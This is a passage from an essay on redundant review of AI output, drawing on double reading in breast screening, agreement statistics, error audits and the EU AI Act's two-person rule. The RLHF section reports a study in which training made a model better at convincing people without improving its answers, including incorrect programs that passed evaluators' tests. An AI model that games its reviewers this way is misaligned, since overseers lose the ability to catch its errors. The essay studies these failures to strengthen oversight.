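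Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge free-text answers without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the same questions (41% against 51%).

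Using a different supplier may not solve the problem. In Hossain and colleagues' comparison of AI judges, the average φ was 0.42 between leading judges from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models. Voting has similar limits. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and that option often won the vote.

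Extra models can still help catch errors when a single objection is enough. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, inserted errors into research papers from eight fields and had six models look for them with the same review software. The best model caught 71.6% and the six together caught 83.3%, so adding the five weaker models reduced the misses by about two-fifths. If the models' misses were independent, all six would have missed fewer than 1% of the errors, rather than the actual 16.7%. Adding models also produces more false alarms, which were already among users' main complaints about the software's comments.

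### When training favours errors that reviewers accept

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards outputs that people rate highly, including any convincing errors.

The earlier example of easy and hard errors shows what this could do to review. There, a reviewer approved 8 of a model's 80 easy errors and 12 of its 20 hard ones. Now suppose that after training, the model's errors have the same mix as the ones the reviewer approved, and that this happens twice:

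| | Hard errors | One reviewer misses | Two reviewers miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 8% | 0.25 |
| After one round | 60% | 40% | 22% | 0.25 |
| After two rounds | 90% | 55% | 32.5% | 0.09 |

The share of errors that both reviewers miss has quadrupled, even though neither reviewer has become worse and the correlation between their misses has fallen.

The total number of errors that escape both reviewers depends on what replaces the rejected ones. If training removed them without introducing new ones, 100 errors would fall to 20 and then 8, and the number that escape would fall from 8 to 4.4 and then 2.6. If the model kept making 100 errors but made them more convincing, the number that escape would rise from 8 to 32.5.

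An early experiment came closer to the second outcome. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people check for.

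Wen and colleagues measured how often individuals accepted an error, so their experiment does not show how often two people would accept the same one. But if training teaches a model to exploit a weakness that most reviewers have, a second reviewer from the same population offers little protection.

Later work suggests how the same pressure could affect image generators. Tan and colleagues write that developers have tuned leading image generators to remove the flaws that people use to spot fakes, such as unnatural lighting. Their participants caught 93% of the fakes from one generator and 48.5% of those from another. This compares two products, so it cannot show that training on approval caused the difference.

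Shared blind spots remain a problem when a model's approval replaces a human's, because an AI judge may reward errors it would make itself. Goel and colleagues found that a stronger model trained on a weaker model's answers improved more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes. The association was much weaker but still present after they adjusted for the accuracy gap between the models.

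In Shi and colleagues' data, people who were given Sonnet's candidate answers were wrong on 79% of the items that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 63% without help. Developers who used the assisted judgements as training feedback would reward more of Sonnet's mistakes.

### What else makes shared blind spots worse?

Many errors in text never come to light by themselves, unlike most missed tumours. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that examined 60 published AI papers and flagged 316 possible mistakes. Researchers confirmed 263, more than four per paper, and considered 86 substantive. The checker caught only 60% of the test mistakes the researchers had inserted, so the papers probably contain more. Peer reviewers do not normally check every formula, so inattention does not explain every missed mistake.

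Reviewers may also know less than the model. Both radiologists in a pair have trained for their task, but an organisation may have nobody who can fully assess a model's work. Few if any of Xu and colleagues' raters could answer the expert-level questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A single rater was right on 9.5% of them, a majority vote on 12.5%, and GPT-5-mini on 19.3%. Adding more such reviewers would not help with questions that none of them can answer.

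As models improve, people have fewer errors to correct. In Xu and colleagues' study, people were right and the model was wrong on only 8.9% of items. That share cannot exceed the model's error rate, and the remaining errors may be on items that people also find hard.

### Where does AI output leave more room for review?

Errors are easier to overlook in long documents, but reviewers may be less likely to miss the same ones. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, the main manuscripts averaged 8,820 words, and many came with code and supplementary files. When one human reviewer made a criticism, another had commented on the same part of the paper 44% of the time. Some of the difference comes from what reviewers chose to mention, but it suggests that they concentrated on different parts. Two people who each read a random half of a document leave about a quarter of it unread, compared with half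 if they both read only the first half. A second reviewer can therefore catch errors in parts the first didn't read, which is less common with a mammogram that both readers view in full.

Errors in AI output also come in many kinds, so reviewers can have different strengths. On robot tasks that named specific objects and actions, Shi and colleagues' committees refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. Sonnet did better on safe tasks, accepting 15 that the committees refused, while the committees accepted one that Sonnet refused. The committees' advantage on unsafe tasks was smaller against Gemini. They refused 20 that Gemini accepted, and Gemini refused eight that they accepted, so these strengths depend on the model as well as the task.

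The most important advantage of reviewing AI output is that an error is already there when the reviewer looks, whereas many of the tumours that both radiologists missed were not. Reviewers can catch a false claim in a summary by checking the source document, and they can find a fault that two people overlooked in code by running the program. But these checks also miss some errors. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the tests its human evaluators had written.

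## How can an organisation find errors that all its reviewers miss?

An organisation can find errors that all its reviewers miss only by getting the right answers for some of the approved work from a source other than those reviewers. It can wait for errors to surface, test reviewers on cases with known answers, plant errors in the work they review, or check a sample of approvals much more thoroughly. Measuring how often reviewers agree takes much less work, but it doesn't reveal these errors, because reviewers who miss the same error also agree.

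### Agreeing because both are wrong

The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree, and 0 when they agree only as often as they would if each had flagged the same number of cases at random.

Suppose two reviewers check 100 AI-written quotations against their company's price list. Both flag 15, each flags another five that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 75, so they agree on 90%. Since each flags 20%, they would both flag 4% and both pass 64% by chance, for 68% agreement. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

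Two reviewers at another office produce the same counts, but their price list is out of date. The 75 quotations they both pass have the old prices and are wrong, while the 15 they both flag have the new prices and are right. Their kappa is also 0.69, even though they both misjudge these 90 quotations and the reviewers with the current list both judge 90 correctly.

### How much do radiologists agree?

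*Variability of radiologists' mammographic interpretations and recommendations for management* (Howard, 1994) describes a Yale study, supervised by Joann Elmore, in which ten radiologists read the same 150 mammograms. The median agreement between pairs was 0.47, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for similar answers. The radiologists' sensitivity ranged from 37% to 85%. For 19% of the women, one radiologist called the mammogram normal and another found it suspicious for cancer. When the ten met to discuss their disagreements, they attributed most of them to differences in what they had seen, how they had characterised it and how worried they had to be before acting.

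Radiologists' sensitivity also varies in ordinary practice. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists reading mammograms show wide variation* reports on a Swedish study of 1,186,045 mammograms, in which sensitivity averaged 63% among the least sensitive quarter of radiologists and 84% among the most sensitive quarter.

*Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of agreement. It covers 401,682 English women whose two readers could not see each other's decisions. Readers agreed on 93.6% of women at their first screening and 97.2% at later ones, when they had earlier mammograms for comparison. Yet kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.62 for both groups, because readers recall fewer women at later screenings and so would agree more often by chance (about 93%, compared with 83%). Quinn and colleagues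 advise against using kappa where positive cases are rare, or to compare groups in which the frequency of positive cases differs.

Other measures of agreement avoid that distortion, but they still count a joint miss as a success. In the same records, doctors found cancer in 6,856 women at that screening, at the next one or between the two. The two readers agreed on 90% of these women, with a kappa of about 0.80. But in 2,925 cases, or 47% of the agreements, both readers had cleared the woman. Many of those tumours were probably not visible yet. Only the later diagnoses revealed that these women had cancer.

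An organisation cannot tell from reviewers' experience which of them will catch each other's errors. Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of American radiologists. A second reader raised the average radiologist's sensitivity by 8% to 14% in relative terms, and false positives by 4% to 10%. Some radiologists gained a good deal of sensitivity with few extra false positives, while others gained little sensitivity and many false positives. Pairing a radiologist with a more experienced one did not necessarily help. Beam and colleagues could distinguish good pairs from bad ones because they knew which women had cancer.

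### Do similar decisions signal accuracy?

Agreement can still help to identify good reviewers when nobody knows the right answers. In *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups* (2019), Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues consider yes-or-no decisions by reviewers who err independently. If one is right with probability p and another with probability q, then

P(they agree) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

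More accurate reviewers agree more often with a colleague, as long as the colleague is right more than half the time. If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time will agree with them on 74% of cases, and a reviewer who is right 60% of the time will agree on only 56%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, those figures become 42% and 48%, so the less accurate reviewer agrees more.

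Kurvers and colleagues used data with known answers to test whether people who agree more with others are also more accurate. Among 101 radiologists, the correlation between accuracy and average agreement with the others was 0.56. It was 0.83 or 0.84 among dermatologists, political forecasters and people guessing which of two cities was larger. Twenty to thirty decisions per person were enough to identify the better performers. Good performers tended to give the same answers, while poor performers made many different mistakes.

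The method failed on cases that most people got wrong. In those cases, the reviewers who agreed most with the others were no more likely to be right. A reviewer who catches an error that everyone else passes looks like an outlier, so an organisation that kept only its most typical reviewers might raise average accuracy but lose the few people who could catch errors that the others miss.

Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to errors that most of them make. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people who never spoke to each other and took the more confident person's answer to each question. This usually beat the better member of the pair, but it did worse on questions that most participants got wrong. Koriat's explanation is that people feel confident about answers that others would also give, whether or not those answers are correct.

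### Estimating joint misses from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking some, releasing them and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This is called capture-recapture, and the same arithmetic can estimate how many errors two reviewers both missed. If reviewer B is just as likely to catch an error whether or not A caught it, then

missed by both = (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

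If reviewers A and B both find the same 60 errors, A alone finds another 20 and B alone finds another 15, the estimated number of errors that neither found is 20 × 15 / 60, or five.

Screening records can test the formula because follow-up shows how many cancers both readers missed. In the Norwegian counts derived earlier from Martiniussen and colleagues, both readers flagged about 2,377 cancers, and just one reader flagged about 823 others. If each reader accounts for half of the 823, the formula predicts that both missed about 71. An uneven split lowers the prediction, to 60 if one reader accounts for 30% and the other for 70%. The actual number was 735, or about 165 counting only cancers that were probably visible.

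The English counts give a similar result. Among the 6,856 women with cancer, both readers flagged 3,251, only the first flagged 262 and only the second flagged 418. The formula predicts that both readers would miss 34, but they both cleared 2,925. As with the earlier English figures, the prediction would be too low even if only 2% of those missed cancers had been visible.

The predictions are too low because reviewers' misses are positively correlated. The earlier mix of 80 easy and 20 hard errors, of which each reviewer misses 10% and 60%, shows how this happens:

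| Errors | Found by both | Only by A | Only by B | Predicted joint misses | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hard | 3.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| All | 68 | 12 | 12 | 2.1 | 8 |

The formula is right for easy errors and hard errors separately, but wrong for the two combined. Most of the errors that both reviewers found are easy, so the overlap overstates how well the reviewers find hard ones. An organisation that can sort errors by difficulty should therefore apply the formula to each group and add the results. Sorting does not help with errors that no reviewer can see, because they are never counted.

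If reviewers have complementary strengths, the estimate is too high instead. For the accountant and lawyer in the earlier example, the estimate would be 5.4% of errors, while the true figure is 1.75%. But most reviewers of the same work have similar training, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum. If even that minimum is unacceptable, the organisation can act without better data.

### Inferring accuracy without an answer key

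Some statistical models estimate each reviewer's accuracy and the probable right answers from the reviewers' decisions alone. The simplest treat reviewers' errors as independent of one another among sound outputs and among faulty ones. These models can be useful, but their results depend heavily on that assumption.

Suppose two equally accurate reviewers agree on 90% of cases. If their errors are independent and they do better than chance, each is right about 95% of the time. But they would also agree on 90% of cases if each were right only 75% of the time and both were wrong on 20% of cases, an error correlation (φ) of 0.73. The reviewers with the outdated price list agreed on 90% of cases, and each was right on 5%.

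With three or more reviewers, a model can allow for some correlation because it has more patterns of agreement to fit, but it must assume what form the correlation takes, for example that it is the same for every kind of case. Adding reviewers does not remove the need for this assumption. If we add 50 errors that no reviewer can distinguish from sound work, the reviewers pass all 50, and the record looks the same as if we had added 50 sound outputs.

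Kurvers and colleagues faced the same limit. In their simulations, agreement usually remained a sign of accuracy even when reviewers' decisions were strongly correlated. But they assumed that the correlation did not differ systematically between groups of people or cases, and they note that agreement can stop being a sign of accuracy if it does. They found no sign of this in their own data, which they could check because they had the right answers.

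### Following up approved work

To find errors that all their readers missed, screening programmes mainly wait for interval cancers to appear. English services then review the earlier mammograms, and Public Health England's *Interval cancers explained* distinguishes those that show no sign of cancer from those with subtle changes that most readers would not have detected. Cancers in the second group are a shared blind spot in the sense used here. A service could collect them to learn which kinds of lesion its readers tend to miss.

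An organisation that reviews AI output could trace each bug report, complaint and correction back to the output its reviewers had approved, and ask whether they could have spotted the error with the information they had. Reviewers who could not have spotted it needed better information. If several reviewers passed similar errors that they could have spotted, the organisation has found a shared blind spot.

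Follow-up misses errors that never surface, and those that do surface are not a random selection. Users will probably report a crash, but a wrong figure in a document that nobody checks may stay there for years. Follow-up is also slow, so an organisation may have replaced the model that made the errors by the time it has enough cases to study.

### Test sets with known answers

Test sets provide answers sooner. Readers in the British screening programme have to take PERFORMS (Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening), a test consisting of sets of 60 difficult cases. The organisers and a panel of experienced radiologists choose the cases and outline each cancer, using biopsy reports. A case counts as healthy only after three years of normal follow-up.

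*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,258 readers with a commercial AI on ten of these sets. The average reader flagged 87.5% of the breasts with cancer, but correctly located and flagged only 83.2% of the cancers. For the AI, the figures were 88.7% and 87.5%. A test that records only whether a reviewer objected will therefore give some credit for objections to the wrong thing. This matters even more for a long report or program, where a reviewer may reject a faulty output because of a harmless detail without noticing the real error.

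About 700 people read each set, so the scheme's organisers could also work out what share of readers miss each cancer. That share is θ in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Cancers with a θ close to 1 are the shared blind spots, which average scores would not reveal.

A test set can include only errors that somebody has found. Taib and colleagues allowed for this when a breast had a known cancer. They ignored any marks outside the cancer's outline because they could not tell whether these were mistakes or cancers that the original readers had missed.

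People may also behave differently in a test. *Assessing reader performance in radiology, an imperfect science* lists four reasons: readers know someone is examining their decisions, the setting is artificial, the permitted answers are simpler than in real work, and abnormal cases are more common. In the PERFORMS sets, 27% of breasts had cancer, compared with fewer than 1% of women at an ordinary screening. Because readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, such a test probably understates how many they miss in practice.

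Test scores seem somewhat related to later work. *Test-set results can predict participants' development in breast-screen cancer detection* followed 41 readers and found a correlation of 0.69 between their sensitivity in the test and the change in their cancer detection rate around the year they first took it. Readers with lower specificity in the test also tended to improve more, so some of them may simply have become more willing to recall women.

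In mammography, biopsies and follow-up provide most of the correct answers for a test set, but for AI-written analysis or advice, the answer key may be expert opinion. *Establishing a gold standard for test sets* points out that using experts this way assumes their judgements differ little. Even if the experts agree, any error they all miss will enter the test set as sound work. The test will then reward reviewers for missing that error and penalise them for catching it.

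### Planted errors

An organisation can plant known errors in ordinary work, which is less artificial than a separate test. Researchers did this when they added 50 cancers to a hospital's screening images. Reviewers work at their usual pace, and errors remain as rare as usual if few are planted. The organisation can then measure the joint miss rate directly. If two reviewers miss the same 16 of 200 planted errors, the rate is 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 13%.

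The organisation can also estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and 40 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which ten got through. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones. Suppose the work contains the familiar 80 easy and 20 hard errors. Two reviewers catch 92 of them and miss eight, but the estimate depends on what the organisation planted:

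| Planted errors | Share caught by the pair | Estimated real errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| All easy | 99% | 1 |
| Same mix as the real ones | 92% | 8 |
| All hard | 64% | 52 |

People who invent errors to test reviewers will probably produce too many easy ones, because they can plant only the kinds they can think of. If they have the same background as the reviewers, they are likely to overlook the same possibilities. Real errors found in follow-up are better to plant, especially those that several reviewers have already passed, though these may be harder to catch than average. They also need to come from the model currently in use, since it may make different mistakes from older ones.

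Planting errors in live work also risks leaving some of them in the output. Someone has to track every planted error and remove the ones that reviewers miss before anyone relies on the output.

### Checking a sample of unanimous approvals

The most direct method is to take a random sample of the outputs that every reviewer approved and examine them far more thoroughly. The organisation does not have to guess what the missed errors look like, and the error rate in the sample estimates the rate among all approvals.

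The drawback is that the sample must be large, because missed errors are usually rare. In the Norwegian records, there were about 165 visible cancers among 437,096 women whom both readers had cleared, so a sample would need about 26,500 women to include ten of them. AI output may contain more errors. If a model makes 50 errors in 1,000 outputs, with the usual mix of easy and hard ones, two reviewers would approve about 870 outputs, four of them faulty. A sample would then need about 2,200 approved outputs to include ten errors.

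Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that errors are rare. If an organisation checks 300 approvals and finds nothing wrong, it can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 approvals could still contain about 100 errors.

The check also has to go beyond what the reviewers did. In the same example, a third reviewer of the same kind would catch only 45% of the errors that the first two had missed, so the organisation would estimate less than half the true rate. A thorough check might mean tracing every claim to its source, running the program on new inputs, or asking a specialist from another field. It will still miss errors that the extra evidence cannot reveal, such as a figure that matches its source when the source is wrong.

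Organisations can find more errors for the same effort by checking the approvals that seem most suspicious. In the study by Hovda and colleagues, about one in 40 of the extra women whom an AI would have sent to the consensus meeting later had an interval cancer. In the other Norwegian records, the rate was about one in 600 among all the women whom both readers had cleared. But a targeted sample cannot give the overall error rate, and it leaves out errors that neither the reviewers nor the AI flag. To know how many errors it is missing, an organisation needs at least part of its sample to be random.

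### Auditing a person and a model together

An organisation that has cases with reliable answers can measure how much a person's errors overlap with a model's. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals do this before adopting a language model as a second opinion. Clinicians would record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital would then give a fixed version of the model the same information and score both responses against an agreed reference answer.

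Each case falls into one of four groups. The percentages come from the hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases mentioned earlier:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 84.5% | 6.0% |
| Clinician wrong | 8.0% | 1.5% |

In 8.0% of cases, only the clinician was wrong, and the model could help correct the error. In 6.0%, only the model was wrong, and it could mislead the clinician. Both were wrong in 1.5% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 2.5%), which is 2.1 times the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent.

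Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if the shared error rate is more than, for example, 1.2 times the rate expected under independence. Here, that limit would be about 0.86%. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the audit is too small to support a decision, and the hospital has to judge more cases or restrict how it uses the model.

Even a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass this test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits at these error rates. In 1,000 cases, they would share about seven errors on average, but the whole confidence interval falls below the limit only if they share two or fewer. In 20,000 cases, they would share about 142 on average and could pass with up to about 145. An audit of 1,000 cases can therefore detect a strong overlap, as it barely does in this example, but it can rarely establish that errors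 are close to independent.

Serious errors are even harder to study, because an outcome that affects 1% of patients would occur only about ten times in 1,000 cases. Amoei and colleagues want a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm, but few hospitals could judge enough such cases to apply it with confidence.

A limit based on a ratio can also favour the wrong pair. If a clinician and a model are each wrong on 20% of cases and both wrong on 4%, their errors are independent and the ratio is 1. If each is wrong on 5% and both are wrong on 0.5%, the ratio is 2, although they share only an eighth as many errors. Amoei and colleagues partly deal with this by also requiring the model to be accurate enough, but a hospital should also limit the shared error rate itself.

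The audit measures clinicians and models working separately, so Amoei and colleagues would repeat it with clinicians who use the model. They know of no hospital that has published the four-way breakdown for its own cases. If the people who set the reference answers make the same mistake as the clinician and the model, the audit will record that case among the 84.5% that both got right.

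## How should redundant review be designed?

The best addition to a review process depends on why the current reviewers miss errors. Suppose an AI model writes a script that moves customer records from one database to another, and two web developers approve it. If both overlooked a swapped column name, a third web developer would probably notice it. If neither knows that one line gives attackers a way in, a security engineer would be a better choice. If the databases store times in different time zones and the script doesn't show it, somebody has to run the script on real records to find the error, which any of the developers could do.

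An organisation can learn which cause is most common by retesting errors that every reviewer approved but an audit later found. It gives these errors to reviewers who have not seen them, mixed with correct outputs so that the reviewers do not expect an error every time.

| Why reviewers missed the error | Result of the retest | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of attention | Most similar reviewers catch it | A similar reviewer |
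| Shared oversight | Similar reviewers miss it again, but others catch it | A reviewer with different training, tools or instructions |
| Missing information | Nobody catches it without further evidence | A new source of evidence |

Most of the interval cancers that two Norwegian radiologists had both missed were probably invisible on the mammogram, so finding them earlier would take a different kind of examination. The radiologists probably missed many of the visible ones through lapses, and another radiologist could help catch those.

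### Adding evidence instead of a reader

The Swedish trial ScreenTrustMRI tested a different examination, MRI, on women whose mammograms had seemed normal. Salim, Crippa and colleagues published the main results in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026. *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026) describes the design. The AI tool AISmartDensity scored the mammograms of 59,810 women with a normal result at Karolinska University Hospital and rated 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high risk. Of these, 1,315 joined the randomised part of the trial, in which some were offered an MRI scan and the rest continued with mammography alone.

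MRI adds information that another reader of the same mammogram would not have. According to Inside Precision Medicine, contrast-enhanced MRI detects early breast cancer better than mammography and stays as sensitive in extremely dense breasts. The AI score combines a woman's underlying risk, the chance that her breast tissue is masking a tumour, and any suspicious signs. A mammogram can therefore show that a tumour would be hard to see, even when no tumour is visible.

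The researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted failures of early detection, meaning interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm, and cancers that had spread to the lymph nodes. Hall reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (2026) that there were 26.1 failures per thousand women without the extra MRI and 4.8 with it, or one fewer failure for every 47 women in the MRI group. If the two groups were about equal in size, these rates correspond to about 17 women without the extra MRI and three with it. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the fivefold ratio is imprecise, and the true ratio could be as low as two.

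The AI was also fairly good at choosing whom to examine. Among the women it rated low risk, the failure rate was just under 3 per thousand. If the trial's participants were typical of the high-risk women, the 7.6% of the cohort rated high risk would have had about 40% of all failures under ordinary screening, and offering MRI to all of them would have prevented about a third of all failures. More than half would still have occurred among the women rated low risk.

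Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per thousand women in ScreenTrustMRI, compared with 4.1 per thousand in an earlier trial, DENSE. Hall describes DENSE as offering MRI only to women with the densest breasts. The difference suggests that AI selects women for MRI better than density alone does, but the two trials had different participants, and neither compared the selection methods directly. ScreenTrustMRI also didn't test how many of the same cancers a third reader would have found on the mammograms.

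The trial took place at one hospital, and the AI tool is still a research product without approval for clinical use. Khusainov (2026), in *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди*, notes that two of the trial's authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. Researchers will need more time to establish whether the earlier diagnoses save lives and justify the cost of the scans.

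For AI output, the equivalent of an MRI scan might be reading the full log of an agent's actions instead of its final report. The equivalent of the AI score would predict where the ordinary review is likely to miss errors. A claim with no source attached deserves a closer look even if it sounds right.

### Three ways to spend the same effort

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them faulty. One reviewer has checked them all and missed 20% of the errors, which leaves ten among roughly 910 approved outputs. The organisation can afford to spend about as much time again, and will correct any error that either check flags. It has three options:

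- A similar reviewer reads everything. This reviewer also misses 20% of errors, and the correlation with the first reviewer's misses (φ) is 0.25.
- A different reviewer reads everything. This one misses 30% of errors, but φ is only 0.05.
- A reviewer spends five times as long on a selected fifth of the approved outputs. The selection contains 70% of the missed errors, and this closer check misses 10% of those.

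The different reviewer and the first one both miss 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.05 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 6.9% of errors, or 3.5 of the 50. The similar reviewer leaves four. The closer check catches 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% of the ten missed errors and leaves 3.7. These assumptions are invented, and small changes to them reverse the ranking:

| Assumption changed | Errors left by similar reviewer | By different reviewer | By selected check |
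|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Similar reviewer's φ is 0.15 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Different reviewer's φ is 0.15 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Selection contains 80% of missed errors | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Selection contains 50% of missed errors | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |

With the other assumptions unchanged, the similar reviewer is the best choice if its φ is below about 0.18. The different reviewer does worse than the similar one if its own φ is above 0.11 or if it misses more than 35% of errors. The selected check is best only if the selection contains at least 73% of the missed errors. A random fifth would contain 20% of them, leaving 8.2 errors.

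Even in this well-studied field, the estimates of φ for two radiologists on visible cancers ranged from 0.1 to 0.3, which is wide enough to change the ranking. An organisation that has not measured its own reviewers' overlap has little basis for preferring a weaker but different reviewer. The 70% selection rate may also be optimistic. In the Norwegian study of the Vara system, the 10% of examinations with the highest AI scores contained 38% of the interval cancers, though many of the other interval cancers were probably invisible.

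When the options are this close, false alarms may determine which one to choose. Under the earlier assumptions, if each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, a similar reviewer adds about 36 false alarms. A different reviewer whose false alarms are independent of the first reviewer's adds about 45. The selected check adds about nine because it covers far fewer outputs.

If four errors remain after two similar reviewers, a check selected to be different may catch more of them than a third similar reviewer. The third reviewer would catch 1.8 if difficulty varies as in the earlier mix of easy and hard errors, but only 0.9 if some errors are invisible to all such reviewers. The different check would catch 2.5 if it still caught 63% of the remaining errors.

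Amoei and colleagues favour targeting review at known weaknesses of the model and the case, rather than reviewing a fixed share of cases. Their triggers for review include unsupported citations, answers that change when the model runs again, and rare or urgent cases. They have not compared the two approaches, and call such a comparison the natural next study. An organisation that adopts targeted review should still check some approvals at random.

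### What should reviewers see, and when?

Reviewers should record a judgement before they see anyone else's, because a visible answer can lead them to repeat an error they would have caught alone. They can then see the other answer and revise their own, keeping both versions on record. This takes longer, since each person must do a full review without the other's marks as a guide. It may also increase false alarms, as blinded reading did in the Netherlands. For low-stakes work, an organisation might reasonably show the AI's answer at once and require independent judgements only on a sample.

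Whether to disclose the source of an answer is harder to settle. Radiologists who knew whether marks came from AI or a colleague corrected more errors, but reviewers in Swedish consensus meetings acted much less often on warnings raised only by AI than on those raised by only one person. A compromise is to tell reviewers what the source examined and how often its past warnings of that kind were right, without saying whether it is a person or a machine. A note might read, "This check did not use earlier images, and one in ten of its calcification warnings led to a diagnosis." Someone has to keep that record up to date, and in a small team the style of a warning will often reveal its source.

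When a clinician and a model disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician. Always deferring to one side would discard what the other contributed. In a specialised field, the second person must also be able to recognise the error. The law firm DLA Piper suggests a tie-breaker or escalation to senior management for high-stakes decisions, but a senior manager may understand the disputed point less well than either reviewer. An organisation could keep a short list of specialists by type of error and send each dispute to the right one, though the specialists would cost more per case and might become a bottleneck.

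A warning should state where the suspected error is, what is wrong, and how someone else can check. An arbitrator can settle a warning like "Line 40 subtracts the discount twice; run the test with two discount codes" in minutes. The British arbitrators got only a box around part of an image from Google's AI, which isn't enough to settle a case that quickly. But requiring strict evidence would discourage reviewers from reporting real problems they can't yet explain. Requiring only a location and a brief reason at first, and leaving the proof to whoever investigates, would lose fewer correct warnings.

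DLA Piper also recommends recording overrides and using patterns of disagreement to improve training and monitoring. Adding the eventual outcome makes these records much more useful, because they then show which dismissed warnings were correct.

### When should one objection be enough?

Organisations often settle disagreements by a vote, but for many AI outputs it is possible to find out who is right. A simple rule is to investigate a lone flag if

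probability that the flag is correct × cost of the error if it escapes > cost of investigating

The two similar reviewers in the earlier example each miss 20% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound outputs. On 1,000 outputs with 50 errors, they disagree about 12 of the errors and about 71 sound outputs, so a flag from only one reviewer is correct about one time in seven. If investigating each disagreement takes an hour and always reaches the right answer, catching those 12 errors takes about 83 hours, or seven hours per error.

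A faster approach is to have a third similar reviewer spend six minutes on each of the 83 disputed outputs and to investigate only the flags this reviewer supports. That would take about 34 hours, including the investigations, but would lose 3.6 of the 12 correct flags. Investigating every disputed output therefore takes about 14 extra hours for each additional error caught. This is worth doing if the harm from a missed error would outweigh those hours, as it usually would for a security hole or a wrong dose. For awkward wording in an internal memo, the third reviewer's vote is enough.

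The calculation assumes that all three reviewers have the same abilities. A lone flag from a specialist, or from someone who checked evidence the others had not seen, should lead to an investigation even where a vote would normally decide.

### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act will soon require redundant human review for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

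The European Commission's *Article 14* prohibits the organisation using such a system from acting on an identification unless at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Both must be competent and trained for the task and have the authority to carry it out. Systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum are exempt only where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The exemption can therefore apply to the uses in which a false match could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

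The rule does not apply yet. Under the original Act, it would have applied from 2 August 2026, but amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date for this category of high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the changes to delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems on the market before the new date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

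The rule lets either person block a false match, so correct objections are not lost in arbitration. Its weak point is that the article does not define "separately". Under the recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people may be the system's operator, and it may be enough for the system to log their verifications automatically. Nothing in the article prevents the second person from seeing that the first has confirmed the match, so two quick confirmations on the same screen might satisfy the rule.

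### Can two people catch a false match between similar faces?

A face recognition system that searches a large database returns the faces most like the one it is given. If the right person is not in the database, the system may return a stranger who looks very similar. The people who verify the match then have a much harder task than telling two random strangers apart, and the resemblance that caused the system's error may mislead them too.

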